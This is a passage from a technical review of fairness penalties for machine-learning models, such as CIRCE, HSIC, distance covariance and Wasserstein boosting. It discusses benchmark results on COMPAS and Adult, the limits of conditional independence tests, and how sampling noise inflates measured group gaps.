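where i and j run over the cases in the batch and k is a Gaussian kernel, with a separate width for each variable. The last factor, cᵢⱼ, measures how similar the residuals of cases i and j are. It starts with the similarity of their attributes, k(aᵢ, aⱼ). It then subtracts the similarity we would expect between aᵢ and the attribute of someone with outcome yⱼ, does the same with i and j swapped, and adds back the similarity we would expect between two people with outcomes yᵢ and yⱼ.

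The penalty is large when cases with similar outcomes and scores also have similar residuals. Pogodin and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian kernels, the penalty's exact value is zero if and only if f ⟂ A | Y. The penalty can also be applied to an internal layer of the network instead of f.

Training takes four steps:

1. Set aside some cases and fit a kernel ridge regression, a smooth curve with a limit on its complexity, that predicts the attribute's kernel features from the outcome. Leave-one-out validation selects the kernel width and the limit, and a shortcut formula gives the validation error without refitting.
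2. Store the fitted regression.
3. For each batch, compute the scores, the prediction loss and CIRCE, using the stored regression for the expected similarities.
4. Multiply CIRCE by the penalty weight, add it to the prediction loss and update the network.

The error in the estimate has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so halving it takes a batch four times as large. The other comes from the regression and shrinks, even in favorable conditions, only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of cases set aside, so halving it takes 16 times as many cases. Batch size still matters, as it does for an unconditional penalty, but it no longer limits how well the regression fits.

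### Experiments

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with two alternatives. The Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC) also uses kernels but needs three regressions, two of them refitted on every batch. Shah and Peters introduced the Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM) in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2019). GCM predicts both the score and the attribute from the outcome and measures the covariance between the residuals. It normally uses the raw variables instead of kernel features, so it can miss nonlinear dependence.

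The first experiments used artificial data, with 8,000 examples for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The network had to predict a target without relying on a variable Z that contributed heavily to it. The researchers measured invariance by changing Z, holding everything else fixed, and recording the variance of the predictions. In the simplest problem, the variance was 0.18 without a penalty and below 0.000003 with any of the three penalties, but the penalties raised the squared error from 0.0002 to about 0.2. In a second problem, the error rose from 0.027 to 1.17 on data scaled to unit variance, so the invariant network was probably no better than one that always predicted the average.

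The penalties performed differently when the variables had up to 20 dimensions. With a high-dimensional Z, CIRCE and HSCIC performed similarly, and GCM lost more accuracy at the same level of invariance. With a high-dimensional conditioning variable, HSCIC got worse as dimensions were added and failed completely at 20, while GCM still lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

In the first image experiment, the network had to predict the vertical position of a shape and ignore its horizontal position. The two positions were correlated in the training images. The researchers also shifted each image vertically at random, which made the horizontal position the more reliable clue. They tested the network on images without the correlation. When the relationship between the positions was linear, CIRCE did about as well as GCM at large penalty weights and better than HSCIC. When it was nonlinear, CIRCE did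 best and GCM did poorly. In the nonlinear case, the horizontal position depended on the square of the recorded variable, which is uncorrelated with the linear residual that GCM uses.

The second image experiment used photographs of 28 people's faces. The network had to estimate the camera's angle and ignore the angle of the light. CIRCE was slightly better than HSCIC, and GCM was numerically unstable.

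The regressions needed little data in these experiments. The researchers set aside 5,898 images of shapes, about 1% of the training set, and 1,267 photographs of faces. Reusing the set-aside images for training made little difference in the nonlinear shape experiment. But the conditioning variable was a single number in both cases, and the researchers had created the correlations. None of the experiments measured fairness between groups of people, so they show that CIRCE works as a penalty but not how much it would help a bank.

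Even with a perfect penalty, there may be no useful model that satisfies equalized odds. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that when the outcome is continuous, a model that always gives the same prediction for the same input may be unable to satisfy equalized odds. Under mild assumptions, a model whose predictions include some randomness can satisfy it without becoming trivial. If a bank's model is not random, a very large weight on CIRCE could therefore push it towards giving everyone the same score.

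### Why no test can certify the result

After training, the bank might want to test whether f ⟂ A | Y holds. Such a test assumes that the condition holds and rejects it if the data fit it badly. A test is valid at the 5% level if it rejects the condition at most 5% of the time when the condition is true. Its power is the chance that it detects a violation when there is one.

Shah and Peters proved that if Y is continuous, no test of conditional independence given Y can be both valid and useful for all continuous distributions. If the test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every such distribution, its power is at most 5% against any violation, regardless of the sample size. Rejecting at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would do as well.

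The theorem does not apply to ordinary independence, because an auditor can shuffle the group labels among all applicants and compare the real data with the shuffled data. With a yes/no outcome, the auditor can shuffle separately among repayers and defaulters. With a continuous outcome, no two applicants have the same value, so the auditor cannot shuffle labels among applicants with the same outcome.

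In an example adapted to lending from He et al., the score and the attribute each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of the share repaid, plus separate random noise. They are independent given the exact outcome, but unless the auditor knows to look at that digit, they appear strongly dependent even among people with almost identical outcomes. For any real violation, some harmless distribution of this kind produces data that the test cannot distinguish from it. A test that keeps false alarms rare for all such distributions must therefore miss the real violation.

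The theorem is less of a problem for a penalty, which only has to push the scores in a useful direction. In the decimal example, CIRCE would wrongly discourage the network from using the thirtieth digit, and the bank would lose nothing of value. But because of the theorem, an audit of the finished model can support a claim of equalized odds for a continuous outcome only if we also assume that the relationships change smoothly with the outcome, which seems reasonable for loan repayments.

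### Errors in the fitted regression

The theorem depends on contrived distributions, so He and colleagues asked why tests also fail on ordinary data. They studied a kernel test called KCI, which predicts both variables from the outcome and subtracts those predictions. If the tester knew the true conditional averages, a valid test with real power would exist, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate them.

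The errors in the two regressions both depend on the outcome, so they can be related, and the residuals then appear dependent even when the variables are not. Testing more cases makes false alarms more likely, because the threshold for reporting dependence falls as the sample grows while the error from a fixed regression does not. In one experiment, the false alarm rate was 21% when the regressions and the dependence relied on the same parts of the conditioning variable, and 10% when they relied on different parts.

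CIRCE corrects only the attribute, which makes it more sensitive to these errors. KCI multiplies the error for one variable by the error for the other, and both may be small. CIRCE multiplies the attribute's error by the score's whole average at each outcome, and *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) describes the resulting term as potentially large. He et al. consider CIRCE useful as a penalty but generally a much worse test than KCI.

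A false alarm in a penalty makes the trained model less accurate. Suppose the regression in the loan example estimates a slope of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone. The residuals become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the average for the perfect model rises from 0 to 0.05. This is the covariance between the model's scores and the group, so the penalty is no longer conditional on repayment. If the regression estimates half of the true slope, the average is 0.025, more than the 0.02 that the biased model gets with a correct regression. The network can reduce the average by making its scores depend less on repayment, which makes them less accurate.

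Because the regression stays the same throughout training, its error pushes the network in the same direction at every step. Unlike random noise from small batches, which partly averages out, this error persists, and a larger penalty weight magnifies it. Pogodin and colleagues saw signs of this with the face photographs, where a version of CIRCE that recentres the scores within each batch was more stable. They attributed the difference to bias in the regression.

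The obvious remedy is to fit the regression on more data. *Practical Kernel Tests* estimates that fitting the conditional averages takes orders of magnitude more data than measuring the covariance of the residuals. It recommends adding records that contain only the variables in the regression, which for CIRCE are the outcome and the attribute. A bank could use old loans for which it knows the borrower's group and repayment but no longer has the application form.

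### The kernel on the outcome

The kernel on the outcome determines how close two outcomes must be for the penalty to compare them. He et al. showed why this matters with two variables whose correlation, given a third variable C, is sin(C). The correlation is positive at some values of C and negative at others, and averages zero. GCM cannot detect this dependence because it compares residuals over all values of C at once, which is equivalent to using an infinitely wide kernel.

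When C follows a standard normal distribution and the true conditional averages are known, the formula gives a dependence of 0.022 for a kernel of width 0.1, 0.101 for width 1 and 0.004 for width 10. The value is low at width 0.1 because too few pairs are left to compare, and at width 10 because the positive and negative correlations cancel.

CIRCE normally uses the same outcome kernel for the regression and for measuring dependence. He and colleagues argue that the two uses can need different kernel widths. For example, group membership might change slowly with the share repaid while the model's bias changes quickly. A kernel suited to the regression would then smooth out the changes in bias.

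A poorly chosen kernel probably does more harm in training than in testing, because a test only fails to detect a violation, while a network trained with the penalty can move towards violations that the kernel doesn't detect. The third model in the loan example, which raises one group 1 score and lowers another, shows what such a solution could look like.

He et al. suggest using separate data to choose the kernel width that makes the dependence largest relative to its noise. This gave tests more power, but it could select a width that picked up regression errors. False alarms rose sharply over a range of widths when the regressions were fitted on 200 cases, but the rate stayed under control with 1,000. A developer who tunes a penalty's kernel this way should therefore check the regression first.

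### Rare outcome classes

Other penalties work with many-valued outcomes. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about the attribute once the outcome is known. *Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) uses conditional distance covariance, which measures whether pairs of people whose scores are far apart also tend to have attributes that are far apart. This penalty compares people with similar outcomes, much as CIRCE does, but needs no separate regression.

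The experiments used yes/no outcomes, so they do not test this advantage. For a network predicting which celebrities annotators had labeled attractive, the penalty reduced the equalized odds gap between men and women from 20.5 points to 0.3 and accuracy from 82.2% to 80.3%.

Any such penalty must give each outcome a weight. Distance covariance compares four people at a time, and Huang and Liu's formula would normally divide by the estimated frequency of the outcome four times. To simplify the computation, they multiply by the fourth power of the frequency, which cancels these divisions. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, get almost the same weights by counting the possible sets of four people within each class.

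These weights give rare classes almost no influence on the penalty. If 90% of applicants repay and 10% default, the repayers get 0.9⁴ / 0.1⁴ = 6,561 times the weight of the defaulters. In the Stanford hospital data, where 2.1% of patients died, the survivors would get about 4.7 million times the weight of those who died. The penalty could be close to zero even if the model treated the patients who died very differently by race.

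Shi and colleagues compare these weights with equal weights for every class. Their bound on the fairness gap within a class grows as the weight on that class shrinks. Their bound on the dependence that remains after training includes a factor that grows when rare classes carry a lot of weight, because a rare class has few examples to learn from. For two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, their formulas give the following values.

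| Weights | Share of the penalty on the rare class | Factor in the bound on the rare class's gap | Factor for estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth power | 0.015% | 81 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.4 | 5.6 |

For the same total penalty, the guarantee for the rare class is 57 times weaker with fourth-power weights. Equal weights protect it better but make the penalty noisier. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which classes the developer wants to protect. Weighting each class by its share of cases is one intermediate option.

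They tested the fourth-power version on biographies from 28 occupations, with gender as the attribute. They doubled the batch size to 256 to include more occupations in each batch, but a batch still has only about nine biographies per occupation on average, and the estimate skips any occupation with fewer than four. The typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 15.6 to 9.0 points, and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. An adversarial method that gives the classes balanced weight did slightly better on both measures, with a gap of 8.9 points and 78.4% accuracy. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and the methods differ in other ways, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the weights.

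CIRCE has a milder form of the same problem. It sums over pairs of people with similar outcomes, so an outcome range with 10% of the applicants supplies only about 1% of the possible pairs. In the example with 90% repayers, the repayers would count 81 times as much as the defaulters. A bank that cares most about applicants with unusual outcomes, such as those who repay almost nothing, could sample them more often or give their pairs more weight.

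## The FFB benchmark: which measure of dependence to penalize

CIRCE was designed for outcomes that take many values. With a yes/no outcome and two groups, a developer can choose among many simpler penalties, but their results are hard to compare across papers because researchers prepare the same datasets differently. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracies published for the Adult census data differed by as much as 17 percentage points. Its Fair Fairness Benchmark runs the main types of penalty on the same data under the same training procedure.

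### Four ways to measure dependence

The simplest penalty is the absolute difference between the groups' mean scores. It takes little computation, and its gradient stays the same size however small the gap becomes. It depends only on the averages, so it is zero for the four lending scores (0.4 and 0.6 in one group, 0.1 and 0.9 in the other).

The prejudice remover, which Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012, penalizes the mutual information between the predicted class ŷ and the group a:

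Σ p(ŷ, a) × log[p(ŷ, a) / (p(ŷ) × p(a))]

The sum runs over the predicted classes and the groups. Counting predicted classes would give no usable gradient, so training uses each group's mean score as its probability of a "yes". The penalty is zero whenever the means are equal, so it misses the same differences as the first penalty. Its gradient also shrinks as the means converge. With two groups of equal size, means of 0.6 and 0.4 give a mutual information of 0.020, and means of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.0002, so a gap ten times smaller gives a penalty a hundred times smaller.

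The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) asks whether people with similar scores also tend to have similar attributes. For n people, it is

HSIC = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ k̃(fᵢ, fⱼ) × l(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where l is the similarity of two people's attributes and k̃ is the similarity of their scores, adjusted so that it averages zero for each person. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that with Gaussian kernels HSIC is zero only if the score and the attribute are independent. As with MMD, a linear kernel on the scores detects only differences in means. They also warn that its value depends strongly on the kernels and on the scale of the variables.

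With two groups coded 0 and 1, and l the product of the codes, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD, where p is one group's share of the data. Penalizing HSIC is therefore the same as penalizing MMD over all cases with a smaller weight. For the four lending scores and a kernel length of 0.5, the squared MMD is 0.40 and HSIC is 0.40 / 16 = 0.025. If one group makes up only 10% of the data, the factor is 0.0081 instead of the 0.0625 for equal groups, so the same λ has about an eighth of the effect. HSIC's practical advantage over MMD is that it also works with attributes that are continuous or have several parts.

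Adversarial training in the benchmark works much as it did at Google, but the second model predicts the group from the scores instead of an internal layer. The method can miss any dependence the second model can't detect. For the four scores, a logistic regression given only the score does no better than guessing, because both groups are centered on 0.5, but a small neural network could learn that scores near the middle belong to group 0. The benchmark also includes LAFTR, in which the second model predicts the group from the classifier's internal representation and the network must also reconstruct its input.

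| Penalty | Value on the four scores | Threshold-free? | Training in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | No, equalizes averages | Responds to λ |
| Prejudice remover | 0 | No, equalizes averages | Responds to λ |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernels | 0.025 | Yes | Responds to λ |
| Adversary on the scores | Depends on the adversary | Only if the adversary is flexible enough | Hard to control |

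### The benchmark's data and results

Han and colleagues used 14 datasets and 45,079 training runs. The tabular datasets cover income, employment, credit, bank marketing and criminal defendants (the COMPAS records, used to predict reoffending within two years). The image datasets contain photographs of faces. They trained networks with two layers of 256 units on the tables and standard image-recognition networks on the photographs. A smaller experiment used online comments.

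The main comparison measured demographic parity by the difference in selection rates at a single threshold and by the threshold-averaged gap, which Han also used in *Retiring ΔDP*. The two measures can differ widely. Without a penalty, the gap between men and women on COMPAS was 13.4 points at one threshold and 5.8 points on average over all thresholds. On Adult the two were closer, at 16.7 and 18.4 points.

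Some popular datasets are poor tests of a penalty. When models predicted whether people had recently moved, the gap between men and women without a penalty was only 0.2 points, which left almost nothing to correct. On the German credit data the gap averaged 7.4 points, but its standard deviation over ten runs was 4.4 points, so one penalty could easily look better or worse than another by chance.

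HSIC gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall, especially on tabular data, but did relatively worse on both with photographs. Han and colleagues judged this from plots of accuracy and fairness relative to the unpenalized model and gave no summary score, so the size of HSIC's lead is unclear. The lead fits the theory, since the difference in means and the prejudice remover do not control the score distribution beyond its mean.

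The adversary on the scores showed no consistent trade-off, which agrees with the experience of Google's teams. LAFTR is also adversarial, but its fairness was the most stable of all the methods during training, so the instability may depend on how the adversary is set up.

For every method except the adversary on the scores, a larger λ generally reduced the gaps. The useful range of λ differed greatly between penalties, so a weight that works for one is no guide to another. Han and colleagues tried weights from 0.2 to 4 for the difference in means and from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC. This difference is partly due to the factor p²(1 − p)² in HSIC.

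The benchmark also showed that λ does not always control fairness. On the online comments, changing λ had no clear effect on either parity gap, although it did change the ratio of selection rates. On tables and images, fairness varied much more between runs than accuracy did. Reducing the learning rate in steps and stopping training once it was very small made the fairness measures more stable. Among networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million parameters, there was no clear relationship between size and fairness.

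The benchmark covers only yes/no outcomes and two groups at a time, and its main comparison concerns demographic parity rather than equalized odds, so the results may not generalize to other settings. It also does not include MMD, but the relationship between HSIC and MMD suggests that an MMD penalty on the scores would have performed much like HSIC, given a suitable kernel and weight.

### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

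Like MMD, the penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* uses average similarities within and between groups, but it takes their logarithms:

log(average k within group 0) + log(average k within group 1) − 2 × log(average k between the groups)

For the four lending scores, this gives −0.08 − 0.62 + 1.26 = 0.56. MMD measures the distance between two vectors that represent the groups' distributions, and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty measures the angle between them. The paper argues that MMD and the difference in means can overstate the gap when the groups' scores have very different spreads, and that using the angle reduces this effect.

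The paper also proves that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence between two normal distributions is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how distributions differ, and takes this as evidence of a tighter bound on unfairness. The proof alone does not show this, because a measure can be made smaller, for example by halving it, without becoming a better guide to the gap between groups.

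The experiments are more informative. They cover four tabular datasets and one set of photographs, with ten random splits of each. The table gives the results for men and women on Adult, with both gaps in percentage points. Equal opportunity here compares true positive rates.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in means | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
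| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The prejudice remover compares only means, but it had the smallest parity gap on Adult and, for both sex and race, on an income dataset from the American Community Survey. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty did best on COMPAS, but by a small margin. Its gap by race was 1.8 points (standard deviation 1.0), against 2.2 (0.7) for HSIC. The MMD baseline compared the groups' internal representations instead of their scores, so it is not a test of MinDiff.

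The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty stands out on equal opportunity. The older penalties widened the equal opportunity gap on Adult, as expected when base rates differ and a penalty equalizes selection rates. It is surprising that an unconditional penalty could make both the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps small, and there is probably a gap elsewhere that these measures miss.

Suppose that the share of high earners is 19 points higher among men, as in the census data that Calders and Verwer studied, and that the model's true positive rate is 45 points above its false positive rate. By Matsui Smola and Smola's bound, the parity gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must then be at least 0.19 × 45, or 8.6 points. The parity gap is 2.4 points and the true positive rates differ by only 2.3, so the false positive rates must differ by at least 6.2. The penalty may have moved unfairness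 from high earners to low earners, and a bank that cared about equalized odds would not be satisfied.

The paper describes the penalty as stable across settings, but its tests on Adult are mixed. Raising the fairness weight from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but fairness worsened at 0.1. A developer would still have to search for the right weight.

### Several attributes at once

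Most of these penalties compare two groups, but a model can treat men and women equally, and young and old equally, while treating combinations of sex and age very differently. This is called fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a bank approves all young men and all older women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, it approves half of the applicants of each sex and half of each age group.

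*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) penalizes distance covariance, which Huang and Liu used in a conditional form. Distance covariance is zero only when the scores and the protected attributes are independent. It works with binary, categorical or continuous attributes, so age does not have to be cut into bands.

They tested two ways to combine attributes. One joins all of a person's attributes into a single vector and computes the distance covariance between that vector and the score. The other, joint distance covariance, measures every dependence among the score and the attributes, including dependence among the attributes themselves, which no model can eliminate. If older defendants are more often White, for example, part of the penalty remains whatever scores the model gives, and a large λ keeps penalizing the model for it.

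The researchers trained networks on COMPAS with sex, ethnicity and age as attributes. They measured inaccuracy by the ranked probability score, which for a yes/no outcome is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They measured unfairness by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each subgroup's distribution of predictions with everyone's and is zero when all the distributions are the same. The table shows averages over ten runs on validation data.

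| λ | Inaccuracy, joined vector | Divergence, joined vector | Inaccuracy, joint measure | Divergence, joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 0.2152 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.050 | 0.2199 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 0.2215 | 0.024 | 0.2242 | 0.019 |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.021 | 0.2265 | 0.020 |

The losses in accuracy look tiny partly because COMPAS outcomes are hard to predict. About 45% of the defendants reoffended, so giving everyone a probability of 0.45 would score about 0.248, and the unpenalized model improves on that by only 0.033. With the joined vector, the model keeps about 95% of this improvement at λ = 10 and 73% at λ = 80. Most of the gain in fairness comes at low λ, and the rest requires a much larger loss of accuracy.

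At moderate weights, the joint measure gave slightly better accuracy for the same fairness, but its divergence stopped falling at about λ = 40 and then rose a little. The joined vector was steadier. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with λ equal to the unpenalized model's loss divided by the value of its penalty, which puts the two terms of the objective on the same scale. This starting point would work for other penalties too.

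This experiment compares two versions of distance covariance, so it does not show that either is better than HSIC, which can also take a vector of attributes.

### A Wasserstein penalty for decision trees

Banks and insurers often use gradient-boosted decision trees, which remain among the best models for tabular data. These models add small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. To fit a tree, the algorithm needs the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to each person's prediction.

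This is awkward for a penalty on score distributions because everyone in the same leaf of a tree gets the same value. The Wasserstein distance matches people by rank, and tied people have no unique rank, so the derivative is not well defined. In Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, the researchers solve this by treating a tied score as if it were very slightly higher than the others. The derivative of the squared distance for a person in group 0 is then

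(2/n₀) × (score − matched score)

where n₀ is the size of group 0 and the matched score is the one at the same rank in group 1. For the lending applicant who scores 0.4, the matched score is 0.1, so the derivative is 0.3 and the penalty pulls the score down. The second derivative is 2/n₀ for everyone in the group. A standard boosting program can use both numbers directly.

Shilova and colleagues compared this method with other fairness methods for boosted trees. For each method, they tried 100 random settings and chose the best by a score that gave accuracy three-quarters of the weight. On income data for 34,003 people in Tennessee, with sex as the attribute, they measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the high earners with few false alarms.

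| Method | Area, demographic parity task | Parity gap | Area, equalized odds task | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.3 | 18.5 | 77.3 | 22.7 |
| Reduction, grid search | 74.2 | 0.9 | 77.1 | 22.2 |
| Reduction, exponentiated gradient | 60.2 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 7.4 |
| FairGBM | not designed for it | | 76.2 | 9.2 |
| OT-FairBoost | 75.6 | 1.4 | 77.4 | 3.1 |

The two reduction methods turn a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some errors count more than others. FairGBM adds constraints on error rates to boosting. OT-FairBoost's advantage is clearest for equalized odds, where it reduced the gap by more than 19 points without losing accuracy. For demographic parity, a Wasserstein post-processing method removed the gap completely with an area of 74.3, but it requires each person's group at prediction time. OT-FairBoost's parity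 gap fell smoothly as λ grew.

The results on a much larger dataset of job advertisements are weaker. With default settings and λ = 10, the parity gap was 1.30 points, compared with 1.35 without a penalty. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one improved more, from 81% to 94%. Those figures imply that the higher selection rate rose from about 7% to about 23%, so the ratio improved mainly because the model selected more people. Training took 243 seconds with the penalty and 12 without it. The experiments include no penalty based on HSIC or MMD, so they show that a Wasserstein penalty works in trees but not that Wasserstein is the best distance for them.

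### Mean parity in regression

All these newer penalties aim to make predictions fully independent of attributes. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) argue that this is often the wrong target when a model predicts an amount. If the concern is that one group gets lower salary recommendations on average, full independence also forces the spread and extremes of the recommendations to match. People in different groups may want different things from a job, such as remote work or flexible hours, and removing every trace of these differences makes the recommendations less useful.

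They penalize the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute:

DPVar = Var(E[f | A])

This is zero exactly when every group has the same average prediction. With a few groups, one can calculate the averages directly. With a continuous attribute, or ten of them, almost every person has a unique value or combination of values, so the researchers train a second network to predict the model's output from the attributes. If it predicts an above-average output for people with a given applicant's attributes, the penalty pushes that applicant's prediction down. The second network has to keep learning because the predictions change as the model trains.

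The paper's artificial example shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. The outcome depends on two features. The first has an average that varies with the attribute, while the second has the same average for everyone but a spread that varies with the attribute. By the paper's formula for linear models, the lowest possible squared error is about 0.03 without a fairness requirement. Mean parity requires dropping the first feature, which raises the error to 1.01. Full independence requires dropping both, which raises it to 6.01, no better than predicting the average for everyone.

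The comparison with other methods is less decisive. Petrulionyte and colleagues built a benchmark from 21 regression datasets, choosing columns to serve as sensitive attributes. One version of their method most often had the lowest error under strict, medium and loose limits on DPVar. But their HSIC baseline used linear kernels and a linear model, because a Gaussian version would have been too slow on the largest datasets. This baseline measures only linear dependence, so beating it is weak evidence of how much requiring full independence raises error. On real data about crime in 1,994 US communities, with ten demographic attributes, the linear HSIC method did about as well as theirs.

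Mean parity doesn't ensure that groups are treated equally when people apply cutoffs to predicted amounts, as they often do. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the same average income for men and women but with a larger variance for one of them, so that the top 10% of predicted earners could all be of the same gender. Suppose the average prediction is $50,000 for both groups and the predictions are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in one group and $20,000 in the other. If a landlord requires a predicted income of $70,000, 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second will qualify, even though DPVar is zero.

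Petrulionyte and colleagues accept this, saying that DPVar leaves the variance and the tails uncontrolled and should not replace full demographic parity where that is required. So the disagreement is mostly about how people will use the predictions. Mean parity is a reasonable goal for an insurer that charges each customer the predicted cost and wants the groups to pay the same on average, but a poor one for a lender that turns predictions into approvals, particularly if the cutoff may change.

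### The size of the differences

For two groups and one threshold, the choice of measure matters much less than the decision to use a penalty. On Adult, all five penalties in the Cauchy-Schwarz comparison cut the parity gap between men and women by 14 to 16 points. The gap varied among the penalties by 2.0 points and accuracy by 1.5 points, about twice the largest standard deviation between data splits. The rankings also change from study to study. HSIC had the best overall trade-off in the benchmark, but in the later comparison on Adult it had the widest parity gap of the five penalties and the second-highest accuracy. Each comparison reports different points on the trade-off, and researchers who propose a new penalty usually find that it performs best. Han and colleagues had no penalty of their own in the benchmark, which makes their result for HSIC more credible.

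The choice of measure matters more when the threshold may move, or when the attributes are continuous or overlap. Even then, it cannot make up for a penalty that compares the wrong cases. On Adult, four of the five unconditional penalties widened the gap in true positive rates from 8 points to between 12 and 20. A bank that wants equal opportunity should therefore switch to a conditional penalty before choosing a measure.

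## The COMPAS experiments: how fairness gaps grow on unseen data

A fairness penalty acts on the training data, but a bank needs its model to be fair to future applicants. A flexible model can learn quirks of its training cases that make it look more accurate or fairer than it is. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on fairness for several of the penalties in the FFB benchmark and derives limits on its size.

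### The fairness generalization error

For demographic parity, Laakom and colleagues measure the gap in a sample as

gap = |sum of scores in group 0 / (n₀ + 2) − sum of scores in group 1 / (n₁ + 2)|

where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. Adding 2 avoids dividing by zero when a sample contains nobody from one group. Otherwise the gap is almost the difference in mean scores, so it is not threshold-free. For equalized odds, they calculate such a gap separately for each outcome class and add the two together.

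The *fairness generalization error* is the average gap on fresh samples of the same size minus the gap on the training sample, averaged over many training samples. If the average gap is 0.01 on training data and 0.04 on new data, the error is 0.03. If the average gap is 0.15 on both, the error is zero, so a small error does not mean a model is fair, as Laakom and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on COMPAS and Adult

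To train on n cases, the researchers drew 2n cases from the dataset and paired them. A coin toss decided which case in each pair went into the training set and which into the test set. They repeated this for 21 draws of cases, with 50 sets of coin tosses per draw, so every point in their plots represents 1,050 training runs. The networks and settings followed the FFB benchmark.

The experiments compared ordinary training with three unconditional penalties (the difference in means, HSIC and the prejudice remover) and two conditional penalties on differences in means. On COMPAS, with gender as the attribute, the fairness gap was larger on unseen data than on training data for every method, including ordinary training. The increase was largest with few training cases. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties made the increase slightly smaller, while others made it larger, in some cases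 doubling it.

A penalty can double the error and still make the model much fairer to new people. Suppose ordinary training gives a gap of 0.14 on the training data and 0.15 on new data, and a penalty brings these down to 0.01 and 0.03. The error doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, but the gap on new data falls from 0.15 to 0.03. The result is mainly a reason not to judge a penalty by the gap on its training data.

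The test gaps also suggest that overfitting was not the only problem. With the difference in means as the penalty, the gap between men and women fell from 0.056 with 250 training cases to 0.026 with 2,500, as we would expect if overfitting caused much of it. With HSIC the gap stayed at about 0.10, and with the prejudice remover it rose from 0.128 to 0.136. Since more data did not shrink the gap with either of these penalties, they were probably too weak for COMPAS at the weights used.

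### Sampling noise in measured gaps

Even a perfectly fair model will usually show a gap on a finite sample, because the sample will favor one group or the other by chance. These differences cancel out on average, but taking absolute values makes them all positive, so the average absolute gap is above zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves this for several common measures of disparity and shows that the distortion is largest when some groups are small.

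For two groups with the same true approval rate p, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

and the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times this. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans, 200 to people in group 0 and 800 to people in group 1, and 10% of each group defaulted. Its model approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly.

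| Comparison | Group 0 | Group 1 | True approval rate | Expected measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 83% | 0.024 |
| Repayers | 180 | 720 | 90% | 0.020 |
| Defaulters | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0.080 |

Adding the gaps for repayers and defaulters gives an average equalized odds gap of 0.10 for a model with no unfairness at all.

A penalty can turn this noise into real unfairness. If a fair model happens to approve 3 points more of group 0 than of the other group in the training data, the penalty pushes group 0's approval rate down by 3 points. This closes the training gap but puts new applicants from group 0 at a disadvantage. If the penalty always removed the whole training gap, the average gap on fresh samples of 1,000 would rise from 0.024 to 0.034, because the noise in the training sample adds to the noise in the new one, and the generalization error would rise from 0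 to 0.034.

Noise produces larger gaps when more groups are compared. If ten groups of 50 people all have a true approval rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 22 points on average. Such small groups are common when researchers combine attributes. Lum and colleagues found that some groups defined by race and gender in the Adult data have fewer than 50 people, and that many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one person.

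They recommend measuring disparity by the variance of the groups' rates, because its distortion is easy to correct:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

An auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the measured disparity. A confidence interval needs a further correction because the usual method, bootstrapping, recalculates the measure on random resamples of the data, which adds a second layer of noise. In an example on the Adult data, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities and the corrected one did not. Lum and colleagues point out that retraining a model to remove a gap that does not exist would probably make the model worse for every group.

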